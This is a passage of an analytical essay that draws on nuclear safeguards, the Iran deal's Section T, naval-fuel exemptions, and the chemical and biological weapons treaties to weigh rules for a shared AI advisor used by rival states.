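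*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran answers that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack it. Soldier of the Pen suggested in June 2025 that if Iran had moved its uranium out of the inspectors' sight, this would be diversion for purposes unknown. On Carlson's reading, the board could not make that finding just because the agency doesn't know where the uranium is, though the agency could still report that it was unable to verify the stock. The quantity rule has not settled the dispute, but it has given the two sides a definite question to argue about: where the 440.9 kg of uranium is. They can ask this without first establishing what Iran intends.

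### Could anyone count advice?

Three properties of plutonium and highly enriched uranium make this system possible. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other. Both are scarce, because making them takes reactors or enrichment plants that few states have. Both are also conserved, so a kilogram moved to a weapons laboratory is missing from the stock it came from.

With a shared advisor, members could try to count answers, tokens or computing time. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

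| | Does a weapon need it? | Is it scarce? | Is it conserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Yes, if the weapon is nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| An answer | Sometimes | Only until someone has it | No |
| Tokens | No fixed amount | Only if members ration them | No, because anyone can copy the text |
| Computing time | No fixed amount | Yes | In part: nobody can spend the same hour twice, but the results can be copied |

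Answers fail most clearly on conservation, because a transport ministry can send the navy a battery design (Q2) and still have the original. An inspector would find every answer in its proper file and nothing missing, even though the navy had a copy.

Members could count tokens more accurately than anyone can weigh plutonium, since the computer that runs the advisor can record each one. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of their usefulness to an army. A faster way to factor large numbers (Q5) might fit on two pages, while a plan for vaccinating a country against influenza (Q6) could run to thousands. A limit on tokens would therefore be more likely to stop the vaccination plan. A state probably cannot build a bomb with less than 8 kg of plutonium, but there is no similar threshold for tokens, because a government might learn from a single sentence what its rival will accept in a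 negotiation (Q4).

Computing time comes closest to nuclear material. Advanced chips are expensive, and an hour on one of them is gone once somebody has used it. The members could compare the hours available with the hours that the chips stood idle and the hours spent on questions in the log:

unexplained time = time available − idle time − time spent on logged questions

A large remainder would mean that somebody had used the advisor without submitting a question to the board. The members could treat this as a breach without knowing what the person had asked, just as inspectors can report missing plutonium without knowing what it is for. A short unsubmitted question would be hard to detect, like a small theft from a large flow of plutonium, because it would use a tiny part of a big data centre's time. But the idea is sound, and the other kinds of rule would all need something like it, since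 a board can only judge the questions it sees.

The computing time a logged question takes does not help to classify it. Improving a warhead (Q1) and planning a vaccination campaign might take the same number of hours. A quantity rule gives clear verdicts that rivals could agree on and check, but only about the amount of use. If the members allowed everyone a fixed number of hours, Q1 would pass as long as the state asking it had hours left, so the rule fails the test of fitting its aim.

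### Judging research that used no nuclear material

The IAEA has faced a similar problem, because much of the work of designing a nuclear weapon uses no nuclear material. Engineers can test explosives, machine parts from other metals and run calculations without it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that a state might break the NPT by making the non-nuclear parts of a bomb and still comply with its safeguards agreement.

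The agency's longest inquiry into such work concerned what it called the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2011 it set out its suspicions under 12 headings in an annex to a report. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, these included management, procurement, and the acquisition of nuclear material and components for an explosive device. The agency believed that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort, the AMAD Plan, before the end of 2003. Senior figures appeared to have overseen it.

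Some of the evidence concerned Iran's exploding bridgewire detonators, which can set off several charges at almost exactly the same moment. Some nuclear weapons need this precision, but Iran told the agency that its detonators were for civilian and conventional military purposes. Inspectors could not determine the purpose by examining a detonator, because its properties would be the same either way. The agency eventually concluded that the detonators had features relevant to a nuclear weapon, but also acknowledged that their civilian and conventional military use was growing. These findings alone do not establish why Iran developed the detonators.

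Iran and the IAEA agreed on a framework for cooperation in November 2013 and on a timetable for resolving the remaining issues in July 2015. The inquiry ended that December with the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The IAEA (2018) later repeated the main finding, that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some activities continued after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort.

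According to the extract in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the IAEA judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. It had no credible indications that such work took place after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it. The agency could therefore conclude that Iran had done research relevant to a weapon even though, as far as it could tell, the research had left no gap in the records of nuclear material.

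The agency reached that conclusion largely from how the different activities fitted together, since each could have had an innocent explanation. Its final assessment came four years after the annex, when the most important events were more than a decade old. A board deciding whether to let an advisor answer a question could hardly wait that long, and it would often have only that one question to go on.

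### The ban on simulating a bomb

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran negotiated it with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In Section T of the deal's first annex, the negotiators tried to avoid repeating the argument over detonators by naming activities that Iran must not carry out.

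The first item prohibits "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". Other items cover explosive systems that detonate at several points and are suitable for a nuclear device, instruments for studying such explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran could ask the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants, for permission for the detonation systems and the instruments, but not for simulating a bomb.

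For a shared advisor, this is a more useful precedent than the accounting of plutonium, because a computer model is information that Iran could copy as easily as it could copy an advisor's answer. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* explains that under a flat ban, where Iran has no accepted use for an item without the commission's approval, any sign that it is working on the item is a breach, and other governments can confront it without first arguing about its intentions. The writer, who had done this kind of work as a diplomat, called the distinction "incredibly useful". Inspectors would not have to prove a purpose, just as they do not when plutonium is missing.

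They would have to find the computer model, though, and this led to a dispute in 2017. On 26 September Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" on Section T. He said Iran had promised in other sections of the deal to declare its activities, place them under safeguards or give inspectors access, but he saw no such promise in Section T. He wanted the participants to clarify what the agency should do. President Donald Trump had to decide by 15 October whether to recertify the deal, and its critics took up Amano's remark.

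The critics' best argument was that inspectors need a starting point. If Iran had declared what relevant equipment it had, where it was and how it was used, the agency could have visited and checked. Without a declaration, inspectors could only wait for outside evidence. Some critics went further and said Iran might already be designing a weapon at military sites it was reluctant to open. They offered no evidence, and according to the Brookings article, they treated an inference from Iran's past as proof.

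Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95% of the work under its ordinary powers. For the rest, it could use the deal's procedure for demanding access to suspicious sites, and sanctions could return if Iran refused. He thought a declaration would help little because Iran would almost certainly leave things out. The Brookings article was more favourable to a declaration, but said it was unlikely to satisfy people who opposed the deal anyway.

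The agency had the right to investigate once it had a lead, but Amano was correct that it had no routine way of finding one. Inspectors can look for the building and uranium supply that an enrichment plant needs, but a simulation needs only a computer and someone who understands the physics. They would most likely have learned of a banned model from a foreign intelligence service. Russia did not want the IAEA to develop new tools for such work because it feared that the agency would extend its mandate into disarmament.

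Blanc also opposed the agency's request for detailed technical specifications of the equipment that should cause concern. These might have seemed helpful because oil exploration laboratories also use multipoint detonation systems, but he warned that Iran could treat a precise list as permission to do anything just below the stated limits. He preferred that the agency investigate each suspicious case in context. That would make the ban harder to evade but would also bring back the judgement about purpose that the flat ban was meant to remove.

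Computer models raised the same problem. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (2024), Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright surveyed several hundred recent Iranian academic publications and examined 157 closely. They concluded that Iran was "likely violating" the ban by spreading weapons-related modelling across universities under civilian or conventional military labels. They also cited an Iranian defence official who said that the organisation the three researchers regard as the successor to the AMAD Plan had contracts with 100 universities.

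The survey by Gorwitz and colleagues is good evidence that Iranian researchers have relevant skills. It is weaker evidence of a breach, because Section T forbids models that simulate a nuclear explosive device, and many of the calculations in the survey only "may be relevant" to one. A physicist can use the same code to study how neutrons move through a reactor or through a bomb. Gorwitz and colleagues acknowledge that the cover stories are often hard to see through, and the same ambiguity makes it hard for an innocent scientist to prove that her work is civilian.

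A board that applied Section T to the shared advisor could refuse Q1 at once, since nobody can improve a warhead without discussing a nuclear explosive device. It would struggle if a member asked, without mentioning a weapon, how a metal shell behaves when explosives compress it from all sides. The ban would not cover the other test questions, because they do not concern nuclear explosives.

Section T had no expiry date, which supporters of the deal often mentioned as a strength. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and the United Nations restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025. The next month, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by any of the deal's restrictions, including the ban on simulating a bomb.

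## Military uses that nuclear treaties permit

A state that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons may not make a nuclear explosive, even to dig a harbour, but it may put a reactor in an attack submarine. The treaty separates explosive from non-explosive uses, whereas a civilian-only rule would have to separate civilian from military ones. For these states, that gives four combinations:

| | Non-explosive | Explosive |
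|---|---|---|
| Civilian | A power station: allowed, with inspections | Blasting a canal: forbidden |
| Military | A submarine reactor: allowed, without routine inspections | A warhead: forbidden |

Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but, as Jonas and Braunstein (2018) point out in *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, the treaty never defines "peaceful purposes", and Articles I and II forbid only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices. Submarine fuel is therefore neither forbidden nor clearly protected. The same is true of depleted uranium, which armies use in tank armour and armour-piercing shells. The US has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, but Jonas and Braunstein argue that US policy should count neither material as peaceful. If they are correct, Article IV gives states no right to submarine fuel, although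 the treaty does not prohibit its use.

### How fuel leaves the inspectors' accounts

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model safeguards agreement known as INFCIRC/153, deals with military uses in paragraph 14. That paragraph would apply if a state wanted to move uranium from a civilian store, where inspectors check it, into a submarine.

The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it has not already promised, in an undertaking covered by the agency's safeguards, to use this uranium only peacefully. It must also make clear that it will not use the uranium for a nuclear explosive while safeguards do not apply.

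The state and the agency then make an arrangement that suspends safeguards only while the uranium is in the military activity. The arrangement must identify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. Safeguards resume as soon as the uranium returns to peaceful use. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uranium outside safeguards, and of any exports of it.

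The last clause limits what the agency may ask. The agency's agreement covers timing, procedure and reporting. It "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", and it may not relate to how the navy uses the uranium. The agency should also agree "as promptly as possible", so the drafters evidently did not want it to decide whether a state ought to have submarines.

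This makes the state's declared purpose important again. A state has to explain the loss of plutonium from a store after it happens, but it explains the use of uranium in a submarine under paragraph 14 in advance, and inspectors must accept an explanation they can check only from the outside.

The broader phrase in the IAEA Statute still applies, however. Under paragraph 24, a state that received the agency's help with a project remains bound by its promise not to use that help to further any military purpose. Suppliers can impose similar conditions. South Korea's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States covers only civilian work, and a South Korean minister said in June 2026 that submarine fuel would need a separate agreement, according to *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Davenport, 2026). Nuclear law therefore restricts a state's use of outside help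 more than its use of its own uranium.

### Three navies and their fuel

No state without nuclear weapons has yet put a nuclear-powered submarine into service under the NPT. Canada planned a fleet in the 1980s but dropped the idea. Three countries are now trying to do so.

| | Fuel | Source of the fuel | Talks with the IAEA in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Weapon-grade uranium | United States and Britain | Under way, no public agreement |
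| Brazil | Low-enriched uranium | Brazil | Under way, no public agreement |
| South Korea | Low-enriched uranium | Unsettled | First technical talks held in October |

Under the 2021 AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain, Australia intends to buy American nuclear-powered submarines and later build others with Britain. Its eight boats will carry conventional weapons. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) estimates that their fuel will be roughly 93 to 97% uranium-235. The suppliers will deliver the fuel in complete, welded units that never need refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or gain access to the reactor cores. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises.

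In June 2026 the AUKUS partners said that Australia's talks with the agency were continuing, including on how to define the material balance area (Fox 2026, in *Agenda item 11*). The partners' own agreement forbids transferring any nuclear material until Australia has an arrangement under Article 14, Australia's version of paragraph 14.

Brazil has been working on a nuclear submarine for much longer than Australia. In December 2021 it told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss "special procedures" for the fuel (IAEA, 2024). Those talks also involve ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear material. Rauf reports that the talks have made more initial progress than Australia's. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the first submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, so there is time to finish the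 talks.

South Korea published its plan for nuclear-powered submarines on 26 May 2026 and hopes to launch the first in the mid-2030s. Its defence minister said they would track North Korea's submarines more covertly and swiftly than diesel boats can, as part of an "underwater kill chain". This purpose is plainly military, but the NPT permits it because it involves no nuclear explosion.

IAEA head Rafael Grossi announced in September that South Korea had formally notified the agency that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). The notice was dated 2 September, and the first technical talks were held on 8 October (함, *한국 핵추진잠수함에 IAEA 첫 긍정 평가”... 협력에 ‘만족’, 남은 과제는?*, 2026). South Korea also told the agency that it would keep enrichment below 20%. In its first report on the project, released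 on 19 November, the agency said it was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation, but the two sides still have to work out how inspectors will verify the fuel.

Davenport reads the May plan as a promise to produce the fuel at home, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks it leaves room for American fuel (*South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines*, 2026). Where the fuel comes from matters because a country that can enrich uranium for a submarine can use the same technology to enrich it for a bomb.

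### A loophole, or what the drafters wanted?

Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapon-grade, outside the agency's system. A tonne of uranium enriched to 93% contains 930 kg of uranium-235, about 37 of the agency's "significant quantities". Inspectors who lose track of such material for years may not be able to work out what happened to it. Rauf also worries that other states will follow the precedent.

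The AUKUS partners answered this kind of criticism on 10 September 2026, in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*. They said that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that paragraph 14 exists to provide for it. They also said that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level if the transfers are not for weapons and comply with safeguards. They promised checks that would let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives.

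They are probably right about the drafters. Paragraph 14 mentions a "non-proscribed military activity", which nobody would write by accident, although it does not mention submarines. Mayhew, who has written in defence of the AUKUS countries' legal position for the European Leadership Network, adds that transfers of highly enriched uranium are not new, since the United States and the Soviet Union supplied it to other countries' research reactors for decades. That precedent only partly applies to submarines, because a research reactor stays in one place and inspectors can visit it. Rauf's objection does not depend on what the drafters intended, because a gap they left deliberately may still be dangerous.

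The welded reactors could help, because inspectors might be able to confirm, without learning how a reactor works, that nobody had opened it. Grossi wants a similar check. The Korea Times reported that, on a visit to Seoul in April 2026, he said inspectors must be able to verify that the material is used only to power a submarine. That is about as far as paragraph 14 allows, because the agency's agreement must not relate to how the material is used.

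Governments also disagree about who should settle the details. At the Board of Governors on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, and that technical talks between Seoul and the agency were not enough. He described the project as the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. The US State Department replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The AUKUS partners had made the same point in September, adding that members are entitled to negotiate in confidence.

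Paragraph 14 requires an agreement with "the Agency" but does not specify whether the staff or the governments give it. In practice both will be involved, because Grossi has said he will send each finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action". Mayhew concedes that this phrase is unclear and expects the board's first decision to set the precedent. But he thinks a committee of governments would do worse than the staff. The last such committee sat from 2005 to 2007 and failed to agree on any recommendation. He also doubts that one model arrangement could suit countries as different as Australia and Brazil.

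Members of a shared advisor would raise the same objection as China whenever the advisor's staff and one government privately agreed on which military questions that government could ask. China's rivalry with all three AUKUS countries is therefore not a good reason to dismiss its objection as politics.

### Euratom leaves defence out

The 1957 treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, requires the European Commission to check that users do not divert nuclear material from their declared uses, which need not be peaceful (Article 77). Article 84 exempts material "intended to meet defence requirements" from these checks. The exemption applies while a state is specially processing the material for defence, and afterwards when the state places or stores it in a military establishment under an operational plan.

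The drafters thus started from intended use but tied it to a visible step. Plutonium in an ordinary civilian store stays under safeguards even if a general plans to use it, and leaves safeguards only when the special processing begins. A question to an advisor involves no such step, because the question doesn't show what a general plans to do with the answer.

The European Court of Justice went further in 2005, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-61/03). Britain's Ministry of Defence had run a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, where it trained staff for nuclear submarines. When the ministry dismantled the reactor, the Commission complained that Britain had not sent it the plans for disposing of the radioactive waste, as the treaty requires. The Commission argued that Article 84 would be unnecessary if the whole treaty excluded defence, so the rules on waste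 had to apply.

The court disagreed. It reasoned that applying the treaty to military installations could harm national defence, and that the drafters would have included a general exception for defence if they had meant the treaty to cover them. Since they had not, the court concluded that the treaty did not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all. It based its decision on the reactor's military use, even though the waste from Greenwich was as radioactive as waste from a university reactor would have been. The court added that protecting health and the environment remained vital, and that other European law might provide that protection.

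A treaty can leave out military uses without forbidding them. Euratom did not cover Britain's naval reactors, so Britain could go on running them with its own fuel and staff. A shared advisor could not be neutral in this way. If a navy asked a question that fell outside the rule, the advisor would either help the navy by answering or refuse, which would amount to a ban.

### Bombs for digging canals

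Conversely, nuclear law forbids civilian nuclear explosions, which many engineers once considered a promising technology. From 1961 to 1973 the United States carried out 27 nuclear tests under Project Plowshare to explore using explosions for excavation and for freeing natural gas from rock. One of them, Sedan, left a crater in Nevada about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred "peaceful nuclear explosions" between 1965 and 1988, and used some of them to put out burning gas wells.

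The NPT's negotiators therefore faced governments that wanted this technology for themselves, and Brazil in particular objected to giving it up. But an explosive that can move a hillside can also destroy a city, and a state that builds and tests one learns how to build a bomb. Articles I and II therefore cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. In return, the negotiators included Article V, under which states with nuclear weapons would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to the others, under international observation and at a price that excluded research costs. This would allow a country to have a canal excavated without possessing the explosive device.

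India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and maintained that the test did not break this promise. Canada had warned that it would not accept any explosion as peaceful, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after the test.

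Examining the device could not have shown Canada or India whether the 1974 nuclear test was peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said publicly in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, but this was 23 years too late to help Canada. India had promised to use Canada's help only for peaceful purposes, so it could defend the test by calling it peaceful. A promise not to make explosives would have ruled out that defence.

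The main nuclear exporters drew that conclusion, and their guidelines published in 1978 required customers to explicitly rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. Argentina and Brazil, which had both insisted on a right to peaceful explosions, renounced them in their 1991 agreement creating ABACC. Their stated reason was that nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful device from a military one, and the ban applies only while that remains true. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban every nuclear explosion. China argued for an exception for peaceful explosions during the negotiations but gave way.

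Governments also gave up little by accepting the ban. Nuclear excavation spread radioactive dust, conventional methods could do most of the same jobs, and no state ever obtained an explosion through Article V. Governments might have defended the civilian use much harder if it had been as valuable as electricity.

### The same narrowing applied to questions

Negotiators made the nuclear limits workable by banning only nuclear explosives, whatever their purpose, and permitting other military uses of nuclear technology. The simplest equivalent for a shared advisor would be a ban on answers that help anyone design or build a nuclear explosive. The members could extend the ban to a few other weapons they all feared.

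Like the ban on bomb simulations in Iran's nuclear deal, this rule would block Q1 whatever reason the member gave, but it would allow the other test questions. A navy could ask for a better submarine battery (Q2) without pretending to be a transport ministry, and an intelligence service could ask for a faster way to factor large numbers (Q5). More seriously, a general staff could ask how to find every submarine a rival has at sea, how to defeat its air defences, or in what order to attack its ports. None of these questions involves a nuclear explosive, but good enough answers might win a war. They could also undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can find all its rival's missile submarines has less reason to fear retaliation.

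Nuclear treaties could permit some military uses because the negotiators had singled out an unusually destructive device, and a submarine reactor does not give a navy anything comparable. With a superhuman advisor, much of the danger may lie in the ordinary military uses that a similarly narrow rule would permit. The members could define such a rule if they wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would not limit the advisor to civilian questions.

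The members could not easily copy the secrecy that paragraph 14 allows either. The agency can respect a navy's secrets because it knows how much uranium went into the submarine and can measure what comes back. If members could ask permitted military questions in confidence, a board that knew only how many questions there were and how long they were could not tell whether one was about a warhead, so someone or something would have to read them all. The advisor could perhaps do this and refuse the forbidden questions without showing the rest to the board, but rival governments would then have to trust it to judge the questions correctly and keep their war plans secret.

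Following the model of Article V, the advisor could give a member the benefit of a dangerous answer without the answer itself. If the advisor found a fast way to factor large numbers, the members could keep the method secret and have the advisor help everyone move to encryption that does not depend on factoring. For Q6, it could design a vaccine and a plan for distributing it without explaining how to make the virus more infectious. This would work only where the benefit can be separated from the method, as when a country uses a canal without learning how to build the bomb that dug it. It would not work for a battery design, because a country needs the design to use it.

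The narrow line governs what states do with their own material. A shared advisor would be closer to the help that the IAEA itself provides, because the advisor's members would own it together and might be paying for one another's military advice. For that help, the agency kept the broader promise not to further any military purpose, which is much harder to define.

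## Definitions by purpose in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The chemical and biological weapons treaties define what they ban by its purpose. The nuclear treaties could ban one kind of device, but chemical weapons were harder to ban because armies have fought with chemicals that industry also needs. Chlorine killed soldiers in 1915 and disinfects drinking water today. Phosgene killed many more in the same war, and factories now use it to make plastics. The record of the chemical and biological treaties is good evidence of how a civilian-only rule, which also depends on purpose, would work for an AI advisor.

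### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. Under Article II, a chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. All toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the "types and quantities" must also be consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

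The definition thus covers every toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose. Article II permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement.

A laboratory that holds a few grams of the nerve agent sarin can plausibly say that it tests gas masks, which is a protective purpose. If it held 50 tonnes, anyone could reject that explanation without knowing the director's intentions, because no one needs that much sarin to test masks. The type of chemical can also cast doubt on a stated purpose, as when a factory claims to make pesticide but its product is too deadly for any farmer to handle. Under one clause, a plant can count as a weapons factory if it makes a potential weapon for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne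 a year.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, in the text NTI reproduces, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because this clause does not mention intention, a scientist who stored far more anthrax than any vaccine project could use would breach it even if she meant no harm.

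The idea of defining these weapons by purpose is older than either treaty. The Trench, a blog on disarmament, traces it to League of Nations technical committees that worked on the problem for several years after the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had developed yet, which a closed list would not have done, though it would have been simpler.

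The Novichok nerve agents show why a list of banned chemicals is not enough. In 2018 attackers used one in England against a former Russian spy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, the convention's members added Novichoks to its lists only in November 2019. A rule based only on those lists would have treated the Novichok as lawful at the time of the attack, but under the general purpose criterion it was a chemical weapon from the day somebody made it to poison people.

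The convention does have lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they determine which activities states must declare and which sites the OPCW inspects. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them, and carries the strictest controls. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be used to make either mustard gas or ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. Blanc feared that Iran would treat a precise list of banned equipment as permission for everything just outside it. The chemical treaty avoids this problem because its purpose criterion also covers chemicals missing from the schedules.

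Inspectors cannot inspect every site, though, and for most unlisted chemicals the general purpose criterion depends on each government's own controls. In *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, Pearson suggested using international programmes on health and environmental hazards to apply the criterion to toxic industrial chemicals.

### What soldiers and police may do with toxic chemicals

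The Chemical Weapons Convention lets armies use toxic chemicals for purposes other than poisoning. An air force may, for example, burn hydrazine, a poisonous rocket fuel, in a missile. The convention is therefore far from a civilian-only rule. It bans one way of harming people, which makes purposes much easier to judge, because an inspector has to decide only whether somebody plans to use a chemical as a poison. "Military purpose" has no comparable physical meaning, since feeding soldiers, forecasting the weather and breaking codes all count if an army does them for a war.

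The exemption for law enforcement has caused more trouble. The convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas, but bans armies from using them as a method of warfare. It defines these agents as unscheduled chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But the purpose it permits is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and Dando (2020) points out that this wording is ambiguous, because if law enforcement is wider than riot control, police might be allowed to use stronger chemicals too.

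In October 2002, Chechen attackers took more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. After three days, Russia's security forces pumped in a gas based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to put everyone to sleep. In all, 130 people died, most of them from the gas. Survivors and relatives of the dead complained of excessive force to the European Court of Human Rights in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). The court ruled that the authorities were entitled to use the gas but had planned the rescue so badly that they violated the hostages' right to life, The Moscow Times (2011) reported.

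A year after the siege, *Towards the Sixth BWC Review Conference and Beyond* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) described the growing interest in "non-lethal" weapons as one of the greatest long-term threats to both treaties. Switzerland raised the matter at the OPCW in 2008, and Australia and the United States later joined it. On 1 December 2021, OPCW members adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It states that using such chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

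The decision relies on advice from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and watches her breathing, but police who fill a theatre with gas cannot control how much each person inhales. People also react differently to the same dose, and the gas has to work fast, so an amount that stops the attackers will probably kill some of the hostages. The supporters could therefore use the words "types and quantities" as the drafters intended, to argue that an aerosol of this type does not fit the purpose of law enforcement, however sincerely the police want to save lives.

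China, Iran, Russia and Syria used the same criterion to argue the opposite. In Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), they said that the convention lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose. They called the decision an amendment in disguise, which the OPCW's governing bodies had no power to make. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021), Switzerland had replied that the decision confirmed what the convention already meant and created no new obligations.

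Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) had set out objections to a draft, some of them weak. Russia warned that the decision might hurt makers of inhaled medicines, but the adopted text expressly leaves other permitted purposes alone. It also complained that there was no list of the banned chemicals, but a purpose rule is supposed to work without a complete list. Russia's own estimates of how many there might be were not much help, since the paper mentioned hundreds of thousands of compounds in commercial use, while Russia's envoy told TASS that there were about 10,000 substances.

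Russia had a stronger case about "law enforcement", which no treaty defines. Each government can decide for itself what counts, and one may call something a police operation that another would call a civil war. Russia also warned that vague terms make accusations easy. The United States was already making such an accusation, saying in a statement reported by Lokmat Times that it had long worried that some countries were using the law enforcement exemption to hide offensive work.

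The members voted 85 to 10 for the decision, with 33 abstentions (Jakob, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). Some abstaining members disliked the process more than the substance. Iran and Russia formally dissociated themselves from it, and Russia later told another OPCW conference that the majority had imposed the decision on the organisation. In 2025 the science board suggested a workshop on these chemicals before the next treaty review (OPCW 2025).

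The majority used the criterion to reach a reasoned answer to a hard case, which "peaceful purposes" did not provide for satellites. But it took them 13 years, and the states that lost the vote deny that the decision binds them.

### Defensive research on germs

In biology, the disputed purpose is usually protection. A laboratory testing a vaccine against a dangerous germ needs the germ, and may want to make a more dangerous version in case an enemy makes one. A laboratory preparing an attack would do the same experiments, at least in the early stages.

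The Soviet Union exploited this after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

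In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, and made harmless bacteria in it. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to check whether the American vaccine would stop it. The government said all three were defensive, and this was probably true, since each addressed a question a defender would ask.

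The copied bomb was the hardest to defend in law, because Article I's second clause, on weapons and equipment "designed to use" germs for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, has no exception for protection. Switzerland had reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the clause covered. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, records that the United States objected. It held that the clause covered items whose design showed they could serve only the banned use, and items intended to be capable of that use. The Red Cross observed that few items would meet these criteria. A copy of a germ bomb might, unless its makers' defensive intention excuses it.

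Rival governments also disagree about ordinary public-health laboratories, which are expected to store dangerous germs. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money. Both denied it and said the work was on disease surveillance. When Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

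### Why nobody inspects for germ weapons

The biological treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW's inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In June 2001, Rosenberg (2001) thought agreement was "almost within our grasp" and warned that an American refusal would signal to potential violators that nobody was prepared to enforce the ban. The United States rejected the draft the next month, arguing that the visits would expose the secrets of its companies and its defensive research without catching cheats.

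The American argument had some merit, because the quantity of a biological agent is poor evidence of a weapons programme. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, but bacteria multiply, so a state could keep a few vials that any hospital laboratory might hold and grow an arsenal from them in weeks. Inspectors could still have noticed large fermenters or equipment for turning germs into fine powder, and surprise visits would have made a programme the size of the Soviet one much harder to run.

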